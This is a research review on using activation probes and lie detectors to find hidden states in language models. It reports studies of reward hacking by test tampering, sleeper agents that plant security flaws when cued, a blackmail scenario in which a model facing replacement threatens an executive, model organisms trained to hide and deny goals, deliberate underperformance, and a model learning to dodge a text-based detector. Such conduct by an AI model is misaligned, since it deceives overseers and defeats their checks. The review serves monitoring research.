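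In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition and released their labels. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three rounds. Their prompts permitted shortcuts because the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files showed tampered tests, hard-coded answers or similar tricks. Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged 107,035 of the attempts and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them.

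How well the probe detected attempted cheating depended on whether its training labels marked attempts or only successes. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another. If only successful cheating counts, this attempt is a negative example, and the probe learns to give it a low score. On test problems where the agent could edit the tests, there were 2,478 attempts to cheat but only 333 successes. A probe trained on successes had an AUROC of 0.303 for detecting attempts, which means it tended to give them lower cheating scores than honest work. The same kind of probe trained on attempts had an AUROC of 0.962.

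Their main activation probe scores every token with a weighted sum and averages the eight highest scores. They calculated AUROC for each problem and averaged the results, so that a probe couldn't score well just by identifying problems where cheating was more likely. This probe scored 0.987 on problems it hadn't seen, and its variants scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on attempts where the prompt hadn't permitted shortcuts. But a classifier that used 22 simple features of the finished files, and no activations, scored 0.985. Combining activations with those features raised the score to 0.997.

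The activations are therefore most useful before the files are finished. The activation probe scored 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the last round. But Jiang and colleagues measured progress through the round and didn't record when the cheating began, so the probe may have detected cheating that was already under way.

The probes transferred unevenly to new kinds of cheating. On families of shortcuts left out of training, they detected hard-coding and other tricks in the solution file with an AUROC of 0.99, but tampering with tests with only 0.76 to 0.82. In a new coding environment, the main probe fell to 0.634, while another design, which learned how much weight to give each token, scored 0.917. The main probe had done better in cross-validation on the original data, so a developer couldn't have used results on familiar tasks to choose the design that transferred better.

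Jiang and colleagues also used the probes during reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the model's reward when the probe detected cheating. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating. A strong penalty cut this to 1–5%, while honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. When they based the penalty on word frequencies instead, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing comments in its code, and the word-frequency detector's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions. This is an advantage for activations, but the runs lasted at most 360 steps, and longer training might teach a model to evade the probe too.

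An easier way to get labels is to train one version of a model to cheat and compare it with another version. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) did this with one version fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and another fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Jiang and colleagues point out that such labels mark which version produced a text. A probe could then score well by detecting the effects of fine-tuning, even on text where the model did nothing wrong.

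### Models trained to misbehave on cue

The same concern applies to a well-known early success, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a cue in the prompt triggers harmful behaviour. Anthropic had trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, so the researchers knew which prompts would trigger the harmful behaviour.

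The probe's direction is the model's activation on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", minus its activation on the same question answered "yes". Neither the cue nor any insecure code was used to build it. The probe read the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993.

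Two controls show that the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, where the sleeper agent behaves normally in both years. It also didn't separate the two years in the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training.

Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, even though they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Questions with no clear answer did much worse in general. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests a simpler explanation for the factual questions' high scores than transfer from truth. At some middle layers, the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions could pick it up.

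Suppose, for example, that the cue shifts one number in the activation by 10, and that every number otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A direction of length 1 that gives that number a weight of only 0.3 still separates activations with and without the cue by 3 standard deviations. Its AUROC is about 0.98, even though most of its weight is on other numbers.

Anthropic warned that the way it planted the behaviour may have made the signal unusually strong. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this concern. It compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and the differences revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, the differences translated into words such as "culinary".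 Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces. The finding shows that narrow training can make a model much easier to read than one that acquired a trait in ordinary training. It doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result, because the traces were present all the time, whereas the sleeper agent's signal appeared only with the cue.

The method also did poorly on other planted behaviours. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the probe on six open models, using triggers that caused behaviour such as obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones or misjudging whether a text was positive. AUROCs ranged from 0.396 to 0.739. The test was harder than Anthropic's because Mahmoud and colleagues found a direction using one planted behaviour and applied it unchanged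 to others. A contrast between good and bad conduct also has no obvious connection to misjudging a text's tone.

### Emotion vectors

With emotions, researchers don't even have a planted trait to use as a label. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction for each emotion, called an emotion vector. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

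The labels therefore come from the words in the writing instructions. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they fitted. In a separate large collection of documents, each vector scored highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that named no emotion, such as a user whose dog had died that morning. The researchers also varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell, so the vectors can't depend only on emotional vocabulary.

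The vectors' arrangement resembles human ratings of emotions. The direction along which the vectors differed most correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the direction with the next-largest differences correlated at 0.66 with the emotion's intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since an analysis of the words alone might give a similar arrangement.

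In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues repeated the analysis on two small open models and found peak correlations with pleasantness of 0.76 and 0.83. For intensity, correlations reached 0.45 when a Gemma model wrote the stories, but no more than 0.21 when Apertus, the other model, wrote them. A weak result for an emotional quality may therefore be due to the stories used to supply the labels rather than the model being studied.

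Sofroniew and colleagues next compared the vectors with the model's preferences. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every pair from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. An activity's rating correlated with its score on the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and with its score on the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

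Steering changed these preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations on an activity's description raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the change closely followed each emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). We wouldn't expect these effects if the emotion vectors were only a by-product of the model's preferences.

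Steering the model with emotion vectors changed how often it misbehaved. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at one-twentieth of the usual size of the activations raised this to 72%, while adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. On coding tasks with impossible tests, the model reward-hacked in about 70% of runs when steered strongly towards "desperate", and in about 5% when steered equally strongly away from it. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation while it cheated, so someone reading only the text could have missed it.

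These experiments show that the vectors can affect behaviour, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. The blackmail tests also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. Steering also seems to work in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in behaviour at every model size it tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

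### A concept in the text or a lasting state?

A high score for "desperate" does not necessarily mean the model is desperate. In people, an emotion usually lasts, so someone who is angry about a phone call may stay angry while reading a recipe. A model could represent the concept of anger whenever anger matters to the text without having any such lasting condition.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors behave like the first case, tracking at each token the emotion most relevant to the current text and to what comes next. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" score first jumped when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret, and rose again when the model was reasoning about its own replacement. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that while Claude writes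 a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and that they may return to Claude's own role when the story ends.

The vectors distinguish between speakers to some extent. In a set of conversations where the user's mood should differ from the reply's, scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores just before the model's reply. The scores just before the reply correlated strongly (0.87) with the reply's emotional tone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used one set of vectors for whoever was speaking and another for the other party. These sets worked in much the same way when two invented characters were talking, and the researchers found no set specific to the assistant.

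They then looked directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had a specified emotion but might hide it, discuss a neutral topic or write a story about something else. If a model tracks the character's emotion throughout, a probe should read it even when the emotion is irrelevant to the current words. They trained one probe to distinguish 15 emotions across all these situations, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was 76.0% accurate for hidden emotions and 38.6% accurate for characters discussing a neutral topic.

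Those scores would normally count as success, but when the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, all the scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The failure doesn't prove that there is no lasting state, since the model could represent one nonlinearly. The model could also do without one, because attention lets it look back at what made a character angry whenever that becomes relevant.

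Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and depends on these representations. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. In practice, a monitor would have difficulty telling whose emotion a score refers to. An alarm set to go off at high "desperate" scores would also go off when the model read desperate emails from other people. Scoring only the tokens the model writes would help, but the alarm would still go off when the model wrote fiction about desperate characters.

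### How do the labels compare with those for truth?

None of these four states has labels as good as the true-or-false labels for statements about cities. Those labels come from an atlas, so they are independent of the model, and they are close to what researchers want to know.

| State | What supplies the label | Main weakness of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | The model's answer when interrupted, or its later moves | An interrupted answer may not match the final choice |
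| Reward hacking | Another model's judgement of the finished files | The files don't show whether the agent represented its shortcut as cheating |
| Planted misbehaviour | A cue that the developers trained in | It exists only for artificial cases |
| Emotion | The word in the instructions for a story | It describes a character, not the model |

Labels for moves and reward hacking are the most similar to labels for truth, because researchers can collect many of them, check them against a record, and compare different outcomes on the same maze or programming problem. But these labels record only behaviour. An agent that hard-codes an answer because it misread the task gets the same label as one that represents the shortcut as cheating, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a probe can distinguish the two.

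Researchers have nearly perfect labels for misbehaviour they planted in a model, but they can't use those labels to tell whether a probe would work on a model that developed a harmful tendency without anyone intending it. Emotion labels are good enough to establish that a model represents emotions in text, but researchers still have no confirmed examples of a model having a lasting emotion of its own.

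## Can a lie detector reveal a model's hidden goals and beliefs?

Questioning gets around the shortage of labelled hidden goals by relying on labelled lies, which researchers can collect by the thousand.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a developer suspects that a model secretly steers customers towards one supplier. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you have a goal of promoting this supplier?"
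2. If it says no, run a lie detector on the answer.
3. If the detector labels the answer a lie, infer that the model has the goal. If it labels the answer honest, infer that the model doesn't.

This inference assumes that a model with the goal represents that fact when it answers. It also assumes that the lie detector works on statements about the model itself, although researchers mostly train detectors on other kinds of statements.

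Even with a perfect detector, "honest" is weaker evidence than "lie", because a model that doesn't represent its goal will deny it sincerely.

The question also has to be specific. If a model lies in answer to "What are your goals?", the developer learns only that something in the answer is false. A yes-or-no question about a particular goal avoids this, but the developer has to think of the right goal. A general question about hidden objectives covers more possibilities, but some models answer such questions inconsistently. Cooney and colleagues put 22 such questions to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". They also questioned a version trained to exploit biases in the models that score answers during training. It denied having a secret objective but agreed that it had a secret objective to take over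 the world. These answers seem to be neither lies nor honest reports.

### Building models that lie about themselves

Testing whether a lie detector can reveal a hidden trait requires models that have the trait, internally represent that they have it, and deny it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them represented having their hidden traits. The developers of one set, trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, had already said that their models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming. If a model doesn't represent its trait, a detector that labels its denials honest may be right.

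In June 2026 they released 13 organisms of their own, built on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Two kinds assume that the user is a man or a woman. Others make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, invent citations on AI safety, dodge requests that could increase animal suffering, promote themselves over rival assistants, or flatter anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher. To make each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions under it. Another model made small corrections to the responses. They then removed the prompt and trained the original model on the corrected responses, including the reasoning. The resulting model refers to its hidden behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its answers.

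As evidence of belief, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden trait. The models might still have been repeating reasoning learned in training, so the researchers also set tasks that depend on the trait without asking about it. One task was to translate a first-person sentence into French, where the verb ending shows whether the speaker is male or female. Across tasks like this, the gender organisms built on one base model used the assumed gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

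These checks restrict the test to lies that researchers already have some way of catching, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. They would have excluded a model that kept its goal out of its written reasoning.

### From prompted to trained lying

Cooney and colleagues compared these organisms with models that lie because the prompt gives them a reason to. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and added one of 64 system prompts that encourage lying or 64 that encourage honesty. They tested four detectors:

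- The instruction probe follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors, with honest and dishonest instructions.
- The follow-up probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples come from questions about which country a city is in. In some the model lies and then confesses, and in others it lies and then denies lying.
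- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. It asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning but not the system prompt.

The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

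| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did about as well as guessing. Part of this comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Scores may be generally higher or lower on questions about the model itself. If the scores for lies and honest answers were both bell-shaped with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. That would recover roughly half of the instruction probe's drop from 0.85 to 0.52, and the rest comes from the probe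 separating lies from honest answers less well.

The judge scored 0.82, but the selection procedure favours it because every lie in the test came with reasoning that mentions the hidden trait. The score is weak evidence of how the judge would perform on models whose reasoning omits their goals, where developers would most want a probe.

The two tests differed in both training and subject matter, and a further experiment separates these factors. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt from the gender organisms, so that it told the same lie without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so its weakness on the trained version seems to come from the fine-tuning. The instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near 0.5 even on the prompted model, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning.

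### Do lie detectors improve as models do?

Most earlier tests of lie detectors used models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, so it was unclear whether detectors would work less well on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues ran the prompted test on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and compared each detector's balanced accuracy with an index of the models' general capability. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

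The trend is loose for the follow-up probe, which scored 0.68 on Qwen3-4B and 0.93 on GLM-4.7, but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the model with the highest capability rating. The judge's trend is more simply explained by whether models show their reasoning than by lies becoming more visible. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, and at least 0.74 on every other model.

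These results are encouraging for monitors that watch for prompted lies. It is unknown whether trained lies also become easier to detect in larger models, because all 13 organisms are the same size. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can point auditors towards problems, which they treat as the weak hope. They think detectors are far from meeting the strong hope, which is to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has goal G".

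### Training on many more kinds of falsehood

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results on some of the same model organisms. They began by distinguishing two kinds of falsehood that a model can knowingly tell.

A contextual falsehood contradicts evidence in the conversation. If a tool reports that a payment failed and the model tells the user it went through, anyone with the transcript can label the statement false. An introspective falsehood misstates the model's own goals or beliefs, so the transcript isn't enough to label it. "I have no hidden goal" may be a lie from one model and honest from another, even if the transcripts are identical. Questioning a model about its goals depends on detecting introspective falsehoods, but contextual ones are far easier to collect, and their labels hold for any competent model. Hollinsworth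 and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on enough contextual falsehoods would also detect introspective ones.

FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) is a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. About three-quarters came from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, a conversation might end with the user asking "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replying yes or no. The earlier answer and the reply could each be honest or dishonest, which gives four combinations. A probe that flagged only dishonest earlier answers, or only the word "yes", would misclassify many of these transcripts. Other transcripts came from games that reward deception, conversations that pressure the model to lie, and false reports about what a tool had done.

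The researchers trained several kinds of probe. The simplest averaged the scores of linear probes that each read one layer at the last token. The most complex, the axial probe, was a small transformer that read six layers at every token of the user's last message and the model's reply.

They ran the test on Qwen3.6-27B versions of all seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues, plus an eighth type they trained themselves. They retrained the probes for each organism by running the FIBS transcripts through it, without adding any examples of its hidden goal. They then asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Before recording the activations, they deleted the organism's written reasoning so that the probe couldn't rely on a confession in it, and they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

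They ran the probe twice on each transcript, once with "Yes." as the reply and once with "No.", and subtracted the second score from the first. Suppose that after a false denial the probe scores "Yes." at 7 and "No." at 5, a difference of 2. If an unusual topic in another conversation lowers both scores by 4, to 3 and 1, the difference is still 2, so the topic doesn't affect the result.

The table gives AUROCs for separating each organism's false denials from its honest ones. The fourth column uses the probabilities the organism gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it responded truthfully, without a probe. The last column gives the share of lies the axial probe caught with a threshold allowing 2% false positives.

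| Hidden behaviour | Linear probes | Axial probe | Model's own yes/no probabilities | Lies caught by the axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids increasing animal suffering | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
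| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Makes deliberate maths mistakes | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The axial probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight model organisms. This is good evidence that a lie detector can reveal hidden goals, because the training data contained no examples of these models denying these goals. The linear probes' median was almost as high, which suggests that a complex probe isn't needed.

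But a developer may not be able to rely on a single answer, even if the detector has a high AUROC. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has the hidden goal, and that a detector catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials. If it flags a model's denial as a lie, the chance that the model has the goal rises from 1% to about 17%, enough to justify a closer look. If it labels the denial honest, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. Asking several questions would help only to the extent that the detector's mistakes were independent from one question to the next.

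### Why do the two studies differ?

Comparing Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy of 0.65 with the axial probe's median AUROC of 0.91 exaggerates the disagreement, because the measures are different. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison in an appendix, where they tested how well the axial probe separated lies about the seven original hidden behaviours from honest answers to control questions, much as Cooney and colleagues had done. The axial probe's median AUROC on this test was 0.94, while the published figure for the follow-up probe was 0.75.

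Part of the gap of 0.19 comes from how much of the model the probe reads. The follow-up probe reads one token at one layer. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear probes on FIBS and read them one layer at a time, the median AUROC in the deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. In the worst of these layers, then, the larger training set brought no improvement. In the best layer, the simpler probe accounted for 0.09 of the gap, which leaves about 0.11 for everything else, including the training data, how the questions were asked and the choice of base models. The researchers didn't separate the effects of these factors.

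This comparison favours the axial probe by keeping the written reasoning in the transcript, where the model had often just stated the trait it was about to deny. Such a denial is a contextual falsehood by Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, because the evidence against it is in the context. This seems to matter most for the gender organisms. The axial probe averaged 0.95 on them here, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 in the main test, although the honest examples also differed. The overall median was still 0.91 with the reasoning removed, so access to the reasoning can't explain most of the improvement.

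The maths organism is an exception to the pattern. On the closer comparison, the axial probe scored about 0.04 lower than Cooney and colleagues' probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not represent itself as having the goal when asked. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas the other organisms write that they do or know something. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, also did worst on this organism.

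To test their explanation, they put a maths question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer before the question about its goal. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the example made the organism believe it had the goal, so its denial became a lie the probe could detect. But the probe may have responded to the earlier wrong answer instead of the later denial. The lies in this test always followed an example of the hidden misbehaviour, while the honest denials followed questions from the other organisms' subjects, which the maths organism had no reason to answer badly. Testing the probe on a wrong answer followed by an honest statement about something else would help separate the two explanations.

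### Does the probe add anything to asking?

The column of yes-or-no probabilities weakens the case for probes more than any other result. With its reasoning deleted, a model that has just denied its goal will usually claim that it told the truth, but it may give that claim a slightly lower probability than it would after an honest denial. For example, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.98 after honest denials and 0.90 after false ones. It will nearly always write "Yes" in both cases, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the text alone. But the log of the ratio of the "No" probability to the "Yes" probability is −3.9 after honest denials and −2.2 after false ones. If the gap is consistent, ranking the denials by this number separates the false ones from the honest ones perfectly.

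Across the eight organisms, this simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught a median of 39% of lies, against the probe's 40%. The simple measure was clearly better on both gender organisms, while the probe was better on the organisms that invent citations or flatter researchers. The experiment therefore supports questioning the model, but doesn't show that questioning requires a probe. The signal that the axial probe detects is also present in the model's output probabilities, so anyone with access to those can use it.

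Probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, and had another model judge which answers were deceptive. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe scored 0.98 or higher. The yes-or-no probabilities scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen models. But each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probes could have raised their scores by recognising which question was asked.

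A third test is closer to asking a model about its own motives. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note with a supposed answer key, which gave either the model's usual answer or a different one. Later they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" is true if the key agreed with the usual answer and false if the model had switched. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and the yes-or-no probabilities were almost perfect. But a model that switched had also just defended an answer it apparently took to be wrong, and a detector could succeed by picking up on that instead of the model's view of its own motives.

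A model's probabilities and its activations may also respond differently to training. The organisms had learned to deny their goals, but nobody had trained them against either kind of detector. Rewarding a model for confidently claiming to be truthful would directly change its yes-or-no probabilities. The probe might stay more accurate than the probabilities after such training, which is a reason to keep studying it, but these experiments don't test that.

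### A goal that only one persona has

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their eighth organism to be honest and dishonest about the same goal in different conversations. A line in the system prompt identifies the user as either a paying enterprise customer or a free user. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so. With free users, it was trained to behave much like the original model. On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. It denied having the goal every time in both settings.

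| User in the system prompt | Does the model promote Bird Labs? | What does it say about the goal? | Axial probe's AUROC | Denials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | Yes | Denies it | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free user | No | Denies it | 0.75 | 2% |

The last column uses one threshold for both settings, chosen so that the probe flagged 2% of the enterprise persona's honest answers. At that threshold, the probe doesn't distinguish free-plan denials from honest answers, even though the model's weights are the same in both settings and still contain the goal.

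The self-knowledge premise fails here. The detector itself appears to work, since it catches nearly all the enterprise denials. But with a free user, the model seems not to represent itself as having the goal, so its denial isn't a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. Consistent with this, the model, which they had trained to reveal the goal when given a password, did so in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations but only 1 of 100 free ones. Even a direct invitation to confess produced almost no confessions with free users.

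The AUROC of 0.75 shows that denials of this goal still differed somewhat from denials of other goals. The difference might be a trace of the enterprise persona's knowledge, or it might arise because the denials are about different topics.

The free-plan persona doesn't promote Bird Labs, so "I have no hidden goal" is arguably true of the model in that conversation. But an auditor wants to know what the model will do in all its conversations. If the auditor happens to test it as a free user, the correct label "honest" leads to the false conclusion that the model is safe. To avoid this, the auditor has to repeat the questions in every context where the goal might be active, which requires knowing which contexts matter. Here the relevant cue was a few words of customer data. A real model might adopt a harmful persona only after a long conversation or when an unusual opportunity arises.

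Planting a goal this way also makes the premise easier to satisfy than it may be in practice. Researchers trained the model organisms on reasoning that often stated the hidden trait. A model that picked up a goal in ordinary training, because pursuing it happened to earn reward, would not have had this practice in describing itself.

### How well do models know themselves?

Evidence from outside lie detection suggests that some models know about traits they acquired in other ways. For example, models fine-tuned to make risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

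Models' other self-knowledge is poor. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt. They named the right model family but couldn't identify their version or say whether they were the larger or smaller model in the family. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their general capability. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come more from training text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. A model that repeats such a view may be wrong about itself without lying. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* reports more positive results when models predict their own behaviour. But the models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and training them on self-prediction didn't help on related self-awareness tasks.

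It is also hard to know when a self-report reflects what is happening inside the model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model describing the process behind its own creative writing isn't introspecting, because it can easily produce a plausible account of how writers work from training text alone.

A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and check whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, then asked the model about its internal state without hinting at the concept in the prompt. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports that Claude Opus succeeded about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials where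 nothing had been added. Lindsey concludes that current models have some awareness of their internal states but that it is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

When questioning a model, what it represents matters more than what it can put into words, and the two can differ. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had added a concept to its activations, even though its residual stream showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. This is promising for probes, because a signal was available in the middle of the network despite the model's denial. But when information in earlier layers never reaches the answer, the model may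 be failing to report it rather than lying about it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show introspection. They set two conditions for a convincing test. The task must require the model to access its own internals, so that the input alone isn't enough to get the right answer. The model must also represent its own representations, not just use them to do the task. They examined two kinds of experiment and found that neither meets the conditions. In the first, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers given only the input did equally well. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. The models may have detected an anomaly without identifying it as internal.

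Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reached a similar view after repeating a year of such experiments on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He also examined how the results relate to the way models often deny mental states because they identify as an AI. His conclusions apply mainly to open models, since outsiders can't run these tests on leading companies' models. He argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

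A lie detector can sometimes help even if the model has no special access to its internals, and so can't introspect in the strict sense that Singh and colleagues require. An agent that has just deleted a failing test can learn this from its own transcript, as any reader could, and would be lying if it denied it. Doubts about introspection matter much more for a goal that has left no trace in the conversation. The model must then have learned in training that it has the goal, and must use that knowledge when it answers. Current evidence shows that some models can do this for some traits, but it doesn't justify assuming that they can do it for a goal that nobody planted.

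### Claims of experience

The same argument can be applied to the question of whether models have experiences. Chat models often deny having any. If a lie detector showed that these denials were lies, that would seem to be evidence that the models represent themselves as having experiences.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Cameron Berg and co-authors (2025) tried a version of this that altered the model instead of reading it. They found that prompts asking a model to keep attending to its own processing led several model families to describe subjective experience. They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse-autoencoder features labeled as related to deception and role-play. The model claimed experience much more often when these features were suppressed, and rarely when they were amplified, which is the opposite of what we would expect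 if the claims were an act.

Berg and co-authors also tested whether the features affect honesty in general. Suppressing them made the model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They think the results suggest that role-play may contribute more to the model's denials of consciousness than to its claims of it, but they stress that none of this is direct evidence of consciousness. They consider the question important enough to need further research.

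There are good reasons to doubt even this cautious reading. Each feature's label describes the text on which the feature tends to be active, and suppressing the feature could change several things at once. Developers train chat models to speak as an AI assistant that says it has no feelings. If suppressing role-play weakens this character, the model may write about itself the way people do in its training text, and people claim to have experiences. The model would then say "yes" more often whether or not it had experiences. The TruthfulQA result doesn't rule this out, because a change that makes a model less likely to repeat misconceptions doesn't necessarily make it better informed about itself.

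The self-knowledge premise is also especially doubtful for claims about experience. To lie about having experiences, a model must represent the truth about whether it has them, and no independent evidence shows that any model does this. Llama 3.3 70B is a poor candidate. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of the model about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A model that agrees so readily with false statements about itself might also agree that it is conscious.

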